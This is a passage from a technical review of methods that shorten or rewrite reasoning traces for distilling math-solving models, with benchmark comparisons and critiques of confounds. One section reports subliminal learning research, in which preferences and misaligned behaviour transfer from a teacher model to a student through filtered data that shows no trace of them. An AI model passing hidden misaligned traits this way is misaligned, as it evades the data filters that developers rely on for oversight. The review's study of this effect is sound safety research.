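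Judges have been less accurate at identifying which steps a solution can do without. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was at most 60% accurate at separating removable steps from important ones, where guessing would score about 50%. A small classifier using the solving model's internal activations reached at least 80%, though the labels also came from a method based on that model's internals. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a more direct test, replacing a step with an altered one and checking whether the solution still works. This requires generating new text for every step, so it takes much more compute than a single judgment.

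Processing by a cheap model need not cost much. Yuan and colleagues spent $20 on labelling and pruning 3,335 traces, about 0.6 cents each.

### Screening in Stepwise-Querying

*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) builds checking into the expansion. The rewriter first writes a candidate answer and a brief numbered solution. It then expands each step in a separate call, given the problem, the candidate answer and the brief solution but not the other expansions. The prompt warns that the candidate answer may be wrong. It tells the rewriter to derive the step from the problem before comparing the result with the candidate, and to propose a correction if it finds an error or a missing case.

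Their example is the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2, with the candidate answer x = 3. A rewriter that only explains this answer can substitute 3, confirm that it works, and stop. One that derives all the cases should also find x = −1. If the verified answer listed only x = 3, an ordinary answer check would reject the more complete solution.

After all the steps have been expanded, the researchers put the expansions in order and screen them. They accept a proposed correction only if it is valid and fits the other steps. An accepted correction can change the final answer, so a wrong first draft can still become a training example. If a contradiction remains, or two corrections to the answer conflict, they exclude the whole example. They also exclude examples that are too long for the student's training window, because truncating them would cut off the answer.

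Separate calls make one mistake less likely to spread through the whole solution. But they all use the same rewriter and start from the same draft, so they can repeat the same mistake. The method also requires many calls, with nine for an eight-step solution before any checking.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the rewriter, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student scored 79.3% on MATH500, up from 70.9% before training. It scored 75.3% when the rewriter instead explained all the steps in one call. Across two rewriters, two students and four benchmarks, the method beat three published alternatives in 14 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons don't show how much the screening contributed, because the way of expanding the solutions also changed.

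Yu, Wang and Wang also found that students trained on unfiltered data did better than students trained only on solutions with correct final answers. In a more controlled test on GSM8K, adding wrong-answer solutions with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points for all four students, while adding those with few valid steps lowered it. Filtering by final answer can therefore discard useful reasoning as well as keep bad reasoning.

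### Duplicates and human reading

Rewriting creates near-duplicates, since the original, shortened and expanded versions share a question and often whole phrases. All versions of a problem should therefore stay together in either the training data or the test data. Yu, Wang and Wang remove near-copies of benchmark problems, which would otherwise inflate the student's scores.

Removing duplicates by meaning is riskier. All correct solutions to the Natalia problem are about the same clips and end in 72, so a loose similarity threshold could delete the rare three-lots method along with the true repeats. Limiting how many versions each original contributes is a safer way to stop a few originals from dominating. Gisler and colleagues take one paraphrase of every available sentence before taking a second of any.

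Human readers can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, but only if it appears in the sample they read. If 1% of rewrites share a fault, 100 random readings have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At five minutes each, those readings take more than eight hours. It also helps to read some rewrites of hard problems, some with extreme length ratios, and some that a filter rejected, which show whether the filter is discarding good solutions.

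### How filtering changes the mix of problems

Even accurate filters change the dataset, because solutions to hard problems fail more often. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 problems are hard. The model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones per attempt. The rewriter preserves the answer in 98% of solutions to easy problems and 80% of solutions to hard ones. The dataset's maker rewrites one correct solution per problem.

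| Procedure | Easy examples | Hard examples | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting problems | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| One attempt | 700 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 617 | 300 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 72 | 10% |
| Four attempts | 700 × 0.9999 × 0.98 = 686 | 300 × 0.7599 × 0.8 = 182 | 21% |
| Four attempts, long original kept if the rewrite fails | 700 × 0.9999 = 700 | 300 × 0.7599 = 228 | 25% |
| Four attempts, then a quota | 426 of the 686 | 182 | 30% |

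The chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 for an easy problem and 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599 for a hard one. With one attempt, most of the drop in the hard problems' share occurs before any rewriting. The solving stage reduces that share from 30% to 12.5% (90 of 720), and failed rewrites reduce it further to 10.4%.

Each remedy has a drawback. Four attempts take up to four times as much compute to generate. A quota restores the original proportions but discards 260 good easy examples. Keeping the long original when the rewrite fails saves 46 hard solutions but makes long answers more common among the hard problems in the dataset.

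More attempts also help less if the hard problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the model solves 150 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 150. The average is still 30%, but four attempts solve only about 146 hard problems instead of 228, and the hard share after rewriting is about 15%. Lee and colleagues found that adding "rescued" solutions, which the model writes after being shown the answers to problems it failed, lowered the student's accuracy by 4.0 points.

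### What filters cannot see

A student model can pick up some of a rewriter's properties even from text that passes every filter. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the same model on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues, the trained copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed between models through numbers.

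The effect occurs mainly when both models start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training on those numbers shifts the copy in the same direction. Another base model represents concepts differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't produce that shift. A model that trains on its own rewrites has the same base as the model that wrote them, unlike a Llama student trained on GPT-4's rewrites.

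In the test closest to rewriting, Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. After the fidelity check described above, they also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. When that animal was the dolphin, a second GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a control trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls. Even paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference for them by 18.1 points.

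Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so their result doesn't show whether the effect occurs without low-rank training.

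Checking for such traits requires testing the models as well as the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the rewriter directly and recording which model produced each example. It would also help to compare the student with a student trained on the original outputs, if the tests are broad. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can also strengthen traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

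## What a model learns from shortened rewrites

Models trained on shortened rewrites usually write shorter solutions. They may have learned to write briefly in all cases, or to fit the length to the problem or the instruction. They may also reason better, if the rewriter removed text that interfered with their reasoning. One accuracy score and one token count can't distinguish these explanations, but comparisons between models trained on different data sometimes can.

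### Originals, shortened versions and labels

The C3oT experiments of December 2024 used long-superseded Llama 2 models, but their design is unusually clear. Kang and colleagues trained one student model on the human-written originals from four datasets, one on GPT-4's shortened versions of them, and one on both.

In the combined dataset, every question appears twice, each time with a length label in front. The label "Answer and provide a detailed thought process:" goes with the original solution, and "Answer and provide as brief a thought process as possible:" goes with the shortened one. Kang and colleagues shuffle the examples, so the two versions of a question aren't marked as a pair. At test time, they put the brief label in front of every question. They also trained another student on the same mixture without labels.

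The table gives the accuracy of the 7B students. Each number in brackets is the length of a student's solutions relative to those of the student trained only on originals. StrategyQA contains commonsense questions that take several steps to answer.

| Training data | GSM8K | MathQA | ECQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 37.4% (1) | 51.5% (1) | 64.0% (1) | 69.7% (1) |
| Shortened only | 31.0% (0.41) | 46.2% (0.70) | 61.9% (0.47) | 67.6% (0.62) |
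| Both, with labels | 36.9% (0.43) | 50.4% (0.73) | 69.4% (0.48) | 72.4% (0.58) |
| Both, without labels | 34.5% (0.64) | 48.1% (0.84) | 66.9% (0.79) | 70.0% (0.90) |

The students in the top two rows trained on the same questions for the same number of updates, so the 6.4-point loss on GSM8K comes from the text of the solutions. GPT-4 had often dropped operations, such as the multiplication in the DVD problem. The loss was smaller on the commonsense questions, which need less calculation.

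Adding the originals and the labels recovered almost all of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, while the solutions stayed nearly as short. It also doubled the training, because each student made two passes over its dataset and this dataset was twice as large. The student without labels had the same text and the same number of updates as the labelled student, so the labels account for the difference between them. Labels raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.4 points and reduced the length ratio from 0.64 to 0.43. With about 1,300 test questions, the 2.4 points could be partly luck, but labels improved both accuracy and brevity on all four datasets and for both the 7B and 13B students.

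The other 3.5 points that separate the unlabelled mixture from the shortened versions alone are harder to explain. They could come from what the student learns from the originals, from the extra updates, or from the longer solutions that the unlabelled student writes. No student was trained for four passes on the shortened versions, which would have helped to settle this. The student trained only on originals also had half as many updates as the labelled student, so the claim that shortening does almost no harm may be too generous. On ECQA, the labelled student beat the originals-only student by 5.4 points although the shortened versions contain no new facts, and the most likely explanation is the extra training.

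It is easy to see why labels help with length. Without them, a student that fits the mixture perfectly learns

p(y | x) = ½ p_long(y | x) + ½ p_short(y | x),

and writes a long solution half the time. With a label c in the prompt, it learns a separate distribution p(y | x, c) for each length. Why the originals should make the short solutions more accurate is less clear. Kang and colleagues suggest that the brief label activates reasoning ability that the student acquired from the originals. This is plausible, since the same parameters produce both kinds of solution, and practice at writing "6 × 2.5 = 15" could make the unwritten multiplication more reliable. But the accuracy scores alone can't confirm it.

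### Several levels in one dataset

Kang and colleagues next shortened the GSM8K solutions to fixed ratios, from 0.5 down to 0 in steps of 0.1, and trained a labelled student at each level. Accuracy fell as they removed more text. Adding the original solutions to the training data helped most at intermediate levels. It helped less at 0.5, where students trained only on shortened solutions did much better than at lower ratios. It barely helped at the most extreme levels, where the text was no longer grammatical, so training on full solutions evidently can't make up for having almost no room to write out the reasoning. For comparison, a student they trained to reason in its internal activations, with no written steps, scored only 11.2%.

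Kang and colleagues then combined all the levels into one dataset, with seven versions of each question and numbered labels such as "compression level of 1". Changing the number at test time changes how much the student writes. This student did better at every level than the students trained on one level each, and at the 0.5 level it beat the student trained only on originals. They take this as a sign that the levels reinforce one another. But if they still made two passes over the data, a student trained on seven versions of each question also got three and a half times as many updates as one trained on two.

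Their last variant looks for the shortest version from which a student can still learn to solve each problem. It begins with the most heavily shortened training set and works toward the longest:

1. Split the training set into five parts, train a model on four of them and test it on the fifth, until every problem has had a turn in the test part.
2. Repeat this with two more random seeds, so that each problem has three attempts.
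3. If at least one attempt is correct, assign the problem to the current level. Otherwise move it on to the next, longer level.
4. Combine the assigned versions with the labelled originals and train the final student.

The 7B student scored 40.9% with solutions about 71% shorter than those of the student trained on originals. The 13B student scored 51.1% with solutions about 78% shorter, compared with 48.1% when trained only on originals. These are C3oT's best results with shortened data, but sorting the problems alone takes 15 training runs per level. A problem needs only one success in three to qualify, so some qualify by luck.

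Kang and colleagues conclude that the student learned to choose an efficient length for each question, but they report only average lengths. An average of 0.29 doesn't show whether hard problems got more space than easy ones. A useful control would have used the same proportions of each level but assigned the levels to problems at random. If that student had done equally well, matching length to difficulty would not have been the cause.

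### Mixing long and short reasoning traces

The C3oT originals are about 100 tokens long. Yu and colleagues applied the labelled mixture to the much longer traces of a reasoning model. They used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1, and added 984 shortened versions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for fewer passes on the mixture than on the originals alone, so both resulting models saw the same number of examples. This removes the main confound in C3oT.

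The training labels were requests for a "detailed" or a "brief" thinking process. At test time, Yu and colleagues normally used a third label that never appeared in training, for an "appropriate" process between the two. The lengths below seem to be in characters.

| Student | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | Length, AIME24 | Length, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.4% | 53.3% | 59.1% | 53,456 | 56,041 |
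| Shortened only | 82.6% | 16.7% | 49.0% | 6,646 | 3,962 |
| Mixture, "appropriate" | 94.6% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 40,251 | 21,996 |
| Mixture, "detailed" | 92.6% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 53,107 | 41,763 |
| Mixture, "brief" | 81.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 4,490 | 4,125 |

With the "appropriate" label, the student's responses were on average 48% shorter than those of the student trained on originals. About three-quarters of that reduction came from GPQA-Diamond. Responses were 30% shorter on MATH500, falling from 12,351 to 8,649 characters, and 25% shorter on AIME24.

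In C3oT, a student trained on both the originals and the shortened versions could write short solutions almost as accurately as long ones. Here, the row for the "brief" label shows that the same kind of training left brief responses about as weak as those of the student trained only on shortened versions. Training on the long solutions apparently did little to improve the short ones. On problems this hard, the student seems to need to write out the long working when it answers.

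The gain in accuracy over the originals may not come entirely from shortening. Yu and colleagues list a training cutoff of 4,096 tokens per example. The long examples average nearly 30,000 characters, probably 7,000 tokens or more, while the shortened ones average about 5,000 characters. If the cutoff applied to both students, many long examples lost their endings, and the student trained only on originals got few examples of how a trace ends. That could explain its very long responses on GPQA-Diamond and part of its lower accuracy.

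A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same 1,000 originals with a limit of 20,000 tokens. Their student averaged 73.5% on the three benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for Yu and colleagues' student trained on originals. Hwang and colleagues list 71.9% for the mixture, but this is exactly the average of Yu and colleagues' published scores, so it may not come from a new training run. Differences in evaluation could explain some of the gap. Still, the mixture probably saves a lot of text without making the student more accurate than well-prepared originals would.

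### Training only on shortened traces

ConMax, published in January 2026, trains the students only on shortened traces. Hu and colleagues started with correct solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for competition-style maths problems. They trained the rewriter on about 6,500 of these and the students on shortened versions of about 9,000 others. The table shows average accuracy and tokens per response on AIME2025, MATH500, AMC23, Minerva and GPQA. The first four test mathematics or quantitative reasoning.

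| Base model | Before training | Original traces | ConMax traces | Traces from a prompted rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.6%, 750 | 36.5%, 6,075 | 39.2%, 4,238 | 28.5%, 1,111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1%, 765 | 54.2%, 8,603 | 53.5%, 4,906 | 38.1%, 1,036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.6%, 748 | 61.1%, 6,481 | 59.6%, 4,593 | 43.6%, 1,070 |

The 7B model's responses became 43% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. The benefit of shorter responses is larger when the model has to be stopped early. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the ConMax student reached a correct answer within 4,000 tokens on about 38% of problems, compared with about 27% for the student trained on original traces.

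The last column shows that these students wrote more than the untrained models but got fewer answers right, so brevity alone can't explain the damage from a poor rewrite. Training had replaced a short method with a slightly longer one that worked less well. A stronger rewriter doesn't reliably prevent this. When Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 shorten the s1K-1.1 traces, their student's average fell from 73.5% to 60.1%.

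Without the score that rewards the rewriter for natural-looking traces, the 7B student's accuracy was 51.4% instead of 53.5%, at 4,264 tokens. So the student does best when the traces both lead to the right answer and read like coherent reasoning.

*Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (Wang, He and colleagues, November 2026) introduces CRAFT, a method that avoids rewriting every solution separately. Solutions to different problems often repeat the same phrases with different names and numbers. CRAFT replaces these details with blanks, groups similar phrases, has a rewriter shorten one example from each group, and applies the edit wherever the phrase occurs. For example, "Leo has 17 pencils left" and "Maya has 5 notebooks left" would share one edit. Compared with rewriting each solution separately, CRAFT cut the rewriter's token budget by a median of 90.7%. The median loss was 1.2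 points when the students' responses were of similar length.

CRAFT uses the base model's own correct solutions, which are ordinary worked solutions and much shorter than reasoning-model traces. For the 7B model on GSM8K, there are about 6,700 solutions, totaling about 1.7 million tokens. The "originals" columns below show results for students trained on the same solutions without shortening.

| Base model and benchmark | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, CRAFT | Tokens, originals | Tokens, CRAFT |
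|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 91.4% | 89.8% | 255 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 70.0% | 65.4% | 565 | 396 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, GSM8K | 94.3% | 93.9% | 257 | 162 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MATH500 | 72.8% | 74.2% | 567 | 386 |

The 7B student lost 4.6 points on MATH500, while the 14B student gained slightly. In the ConMax results, the larger students did worse relative to the originals and the smallest one gained. The two experiments show no simple relationship between model size and the effect of shortening, which probably depends on the traces and on what the rewriter removes.

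### How closely students copy length

The most direct test of the length habit comes from an experiment of January 2026 that deletes tokens instead of asking a model for a rewrite. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, start with a correct solution and remove one token at a time. At each step they delete token i*, the one whose loss does least harm to the probability of everything that remains:

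i* = argmax log P(R without token i, A | Q),

where Q is the question, R the reasoning still left, A the answer and P the probability under a scoring model. The procedure tends to delete pronouns early and keep numbers and equations. Because it stops at an exact length, it gives tighter control than a prompt can.

On GSM8K, students wrote almost exactly as briefly as their training data.

| Share of tokens kept in training data | Student's average length | Length ratio of student's output |
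|---|---|---|
| 100% | 189 tokens | 1 |
| 90% | 161 tokens | 0.85 |
| 80% | 148 tokens | 0.78 |
| 70% | 134 tokens | 0.71 |

The students also copied the style of the pruned solutions. They left out some articles, prepositions and punctuation and sometimes ran two steps together, even though they weren't instructed to be brief.

In other experiments, students matched the length of their training solutions about as closely. In a version of CRAFT that deletes words instead of rewriting them, the training solutions for GSM8K were 47% shorter and the student's solutions were 46% shorter. The C3oT students trained only on shortened GSM8K solutions had a ratio of 0.41, against 0.45 in the data. On MathQA, the ratio was 0.70 for the students and 0.69 in the data. The match was looser on StrategyQA, with 0.62 for the students and 0.50 in the data.

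Almost any shortened text can easily teach a student model to be brief, but how much accuracy the student keeps depends on which parts of the text are kept. Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared their data with solutions cut to the same length by other methods, including random deletion and deletion based on how predictable each token is. Students trained on their data did best at every length tested.

### Can the student choose a length?

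Labelled data teaches a student to change its length on request. The C3oT labels made solutions shorter in all eight comparisons with unlabelled mixtures. When Yu and colleagues' student was given "appropriate", a label it had never trained on, its response lengths fell between those for "brief" and "detailed" on both AIME24 and GPQA-Diamond, so it hadn't just memorised one typical length.

Some models can do much of this shortening without training. In the CRAFT experiments, prompting the untrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to use half the usual length cut its GSM8K solutions to 116 tokens with 93.0% accuracy. The student trained on CRAFT's shortened solutions scored 93.9% but used 162 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, length instructions made the solutions 9 to 51 tokens longer. A prompt is worth trying before building a dataset, and its results are a useful baseline for any trained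 student.

Choosing a suitable length without being told is harder, and there is less evidence that models learn to do it. Their responses do vary in length, but not always sensibly. Yu and colleagues found that their student's wrong answers were on average 3.6 times as long as its correct ones. This could be because harder problems need more work, or because the student kept writing when it couldn't find a solution.

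Hwang and colleagues removed steps from the middle of long traces and kept the beginning and end. A student trained on the trimmed traces wrote less than a student trained on full traces when the latter had used more than 15,000 tokens, and more when it had been brief. Some of this pattern would appear even between two runs of one model, because the responses are grouped by the length of the first student's response, and an unusually long response is likely to be followed by a more typical one. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the second student was better at matching length to the needs of each problem.

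The best evidence comes from *Think Less, Locally*, which uses shorter continuations as the preferred answers in preference pairs. The pairs target places where the model could already have finished, so they don't reward brevity everywhere. Training on maths alone shortened responses by 42% to 45% on maths and by 23% to 36% on programming, with equal or better accuracy. If the model had simply learned to stop sooner everywhere, it would probably have lost some accuracy on problems that needed more work. The transfer to programming also suggests that the model learned more than how to imitate short maths solutions.

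### Does the reasoning improve?

Students trained on good shortened data learn to fit a complete solution into fewer tokens, rather than simply stopping early. CRAFT cut off Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning after about 177 tokens on GSM8K and made it answer, and it got 34.9% right. The trained student got 89.8% right using 156 tokens.

The model may also become better at solving problems, but most of the apparent gains have another possible explanation. C3oT's labelled students had extra updates, and the long-short mixture was compared with a student whose long examples may have been cut off before the end. The per-problem version of C3oT is stronger evidence. It scored four points higher than the ordinary labelled version on GSM8K, although both datasets pair an original with a shortened version. However, its sorting procedure tested each problem repeatedly, and no control shows whether the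 gain came from better-matched lengths or from a wider mix of lengths.

ConMax's 3B student scored 2.7 points higher than a student trained on the original traces for the same problems. Shortened traces may help small models, which could struggle to imitate long traces full of detours. But the student gained 6.4 points on GPQA and lost 2.2 on MATH500, and larger students in the same experiment showed no overall gain.

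When Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of the training traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME24, where the score rose from 64.4% to 68.9%, or about four more correct answers in 90 attempts. Three other combinations of model and dataset also gained 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the effect may be real. If so, some of the text in long traces is unhelpful as training material, but that wouldn't show that brevity makes a model reason better.

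## Training a model on its own concise answers

A model can often write a short, correct solution without anyone rewriting a long one. In self-sampling, developers get the model to answer concisely, then train it on those answers so that it answers concisely without being asked. Training on text the model could have written itself may do less damage than training on another model's prose.

### Why a model's own words may be easier to learn

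Fine-tuning raises a target token's raw score more strongly when the student gave that token a low probability. For a token with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. The size of the slope is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, which is almost ten times as large.

Another model's solution can contain many tokens that are unlikely under the student model but have nothing to do with the mathematics, such as an unfamiliar phrase or a different way of writing a fraction. Training the student to match this style changes parameters it also uses for reasoning, which could make its reasoning worse.

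Yang and colleagues give another reason, which is that training a student only on a stronger model's text gives it no practice continuing from its own imperfect steps, so at test time it may not recover from them and its errors can accumulate.

The most direct evidence on these arguments comes from experiments that compare training the same student model on its own solutions with training it on solutions from another source.

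### Keeping the shortest of several solutions

Munkhbat and colleagues ran such a comparison in February 2025, with five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their simplest method samples 16 solutions to each training question and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one. They select within each question because taking the shortest solutions from the whole pool would fill the dataset with easy problems. The dataset excludes questions that the model never solves. Selecting for length also favours whichever approach to a problem is briefest, which changes the mix of approaches in the data.

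On GSM8K and MATH (a collection of competition problems), this shortened the students' solutions by only 12% on average. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so doubling the reduction achieved with 16 samples would take 256.

Concise examples in the prompt work much better. Munkhbat and colleagues put eight concise worked solutions before the question and sampled one answer. When humans wrote the examples, these answers were shorter on average than the shortest of 256 answers sampled without examples. Their best method for shortening answers combines examples with repeated sampling. It samples 16 solutions with examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16 without examples, then keeps the shortest correct one. The samples without examples help with hard questions that the model can't solve briefly.

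The table shows averages over the five models. In the last two rows, the students trained on solutions that GPT-4o or people had written.

| Training data | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Own solutions, shortest of 16 | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| Own solutions, examples and shortest combined | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |
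| GPT-4o's solutions | 76.4% | 156 | 40.4% | 400 |
| Human solutions | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |

The combined method cut the number of tokens by about 30% across the two benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on GSM8K and did not fall on MATH.

Munkhbat and colleagues conclude that self-training preserves accuracy better than training on outside solutions. On GSM8K, however, students trained on GPT-4o's solutions were as accurate as those trained on their own, with answers of almost the same length. The evidence for self-training comes from MATH, where students trained on GPT-4o's solutions scored seven points lower while writing more. Length can't explain that gap, but the choice of problems might, because the self-written data left out every problem the student never solved, while GPT-4o's solutions could include them. The effect of GPT-4o's solutions on MATH also varied widely among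 the five models. Training on human solutions lowered accuracy the most, but it also led to the shortest answers, so some of the loss probably came from writing too little reasoning.

Training on the shortest solution to each question also taught the students to adjust the length of their answers to the problem's difficulty, rather than learn one typical length. They cut 20% to 40% of their tokens on the easiest two of MATH's five difficulty levels, and less as problems got harder.

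### Several questions in one prompt

Shortest-of-N selection reduces token use very little in models that write long reasoning traces. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied it to three such models. It reduced one model's average token use by 5.9% and left the other two almost unchanged. Training on preference pairs that ranked the shortest correct trace above the longest had a larger effect, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.3 points.

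ConPress gets shorter reasoning traces by asking several unrelated questions in one prompt. Deng and colleagues found that adding even a trivial second question, "1+1=?", shortened the trace for the first by 43% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 49% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while an instruction to be concise shortened it by 23% and 25%. The difficulty of the added question hardly mattered, so the models don't seem to be shortening the first trace to leave room for more work. Deng and colleagues attribute the effect to "contextual pressure", but this term mostly describes the effect rather than explaining it.

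With eight questions in the prompt, traces were 63% to 67% shorter, but accuracy also fell. Deng and colleagues therefore use three questions at a time and check each answer. They build the training data in four steps:

1. Combine questions from a pool of about 8,000 maths problems into prompts of three.
2. Sample responses and split them into separate solutions.
3. Discard solutions with wrong answers, then keep the shortest correct one for each question.
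4. Fine-tune the same model on each question by itself, paired with its short solution.

For the 7B model, about 24,000 responses produced 51,000 separate solutions, of which 84.9% were correct. About 8,000 became training examples. The whole process, including fine-tuning, took about 84 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Shortest of N | ConPress |
|---|---|---|---|
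| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH500 | 95.6%, 6,634 tokens | 96.0%, 6,062 | 96.0%, 2,661 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME25 | 72.5%, 21,442 tokens | 72.9%, 21,085 | 70.1%, 14,258 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 91.6%, 3,136 tokens | 92.8%, 3,148 | 92.4%, 1,720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME25 | 37.9%, 10,643 tokens | 41.7%, 10,541 | 37.5%, 8,698 |

After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used nearly 60% fewer tokens on MATH500 and 33% fewer on AIME25, the 2025 AIME. Its accuracy on AIME25 fell by 2.4 points, or about six of 240 attempts, which could be chance. Before training, the model already solved more than 95% of MATH500 problems, and its responses had plenty of text it could cut. The 7B model, which wrote less before training, shortened its AIME25 responses by only 18%.

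### A concise copy of the model as teacher

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced another method, which doesn't need a dataset of short solutions. The method, first called OPSDC and later renamed CRISP, uses two copies of one model. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets an instruction to be concise, such as to "avoid unnecessary elaboration, redundant steps, or restating the problem".

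The student writes a solution in its usual way. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, given what the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher never writes a solution, and training doesn't check the student's answer.

The measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If q is the student's distribution over the next token v, and p is the teacher's, CRISP minimises

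D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ].

For each possible token, it takes the log ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, then averages these ratios, weighting each by the student's probability for that token. The result is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

Suppose the student has just worked out that Natalia sold 72 clips. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "Wait", which would start another check, and 0.4 to "So", which would lead to the answer. The teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms. The student can reduce it by writing "Wait" less often.

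This version is called the reverse KL because the average uses the student's probabilities. The forward KL, D(p ‖ q), uses the teacher's. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while the reverse KL lets it concentrate on part of that range.

Suppose the teacher uses the three Natalia methods with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and treat each method as a single token. The student drops the three-lots method, which has the 2% probability, and keeps the other two in the same ratio. The reverse KL is then only log(1/0.98), about 0.02, so it barely penalizes the student for losing a rare method. The forward KL is infinite, because the teacher sometimes uses a method that the student never does.

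### Does CRISP make models more accurate?

Sang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B used 57% to 59% fewer tokens on MATH500 while gaining 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy. They argued that much of what reasoning models write is harmful because every unnecessary token compounds errors. The abstract of the renamed paper, *CRISP*, reports the same gains.

A token limit can produce such gains by itself. If a model needs 12,000 tokens to solve a problem and the test's limit is 8,000, it gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. A student model that writes half as much finishes within the limit and appears to reason better.

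Two sets of results for the same base model show how much the limit on response length matters. In *Better Starts, Better Ends*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented CRISP and stopped every response at 8,192 tokens. Sang and colleagues used a limit of 30,000 tokens for the results on the *CRISP* Hugging Face page, where they published their trained models. The table uses the page's results for the plain instruction to be concise.

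| Qwen3-8B | Before training, 8,192-token limit | CRISP, 8,192-token limit | Before training, 30,000-token limit | CRISP, 30,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.2% | 89.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| AIME24 | 38.3% | 53.3% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| AIME25 | 26.3% | 39.6% | 70.4% | 58.8% |

CRISP seems to add 15 points on AIME24 with the tight limit but loses three with the generous one. The training set-ups and graders differ, and Dong and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each benchmark, but these differences are unlikely to explain why the base score doubles from 38.3% to 76.2%.

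The newer baselines, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, already score 95.7% and 93.0% on MATH500, so neither can reproduce the original 16-point gain. A token limit probably explains most of that gain. Grading may explain some of it, since the newer tests accept a final answer in either of two formats.

The token savings hold up better at the generous limit, where Qwen3-8B still used 57% fewer tokens on MATH500 with no loss of accuracy. It cut less from the harder AIME25 problems, using 28% fewer tokens, but still lost 11.6 points. Scores on AIME's 30 problems are noisy, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between single runs of one model. But the CRISP scores average eight runs, and Qwen3-14B also lost 6.3 points on AIME25, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

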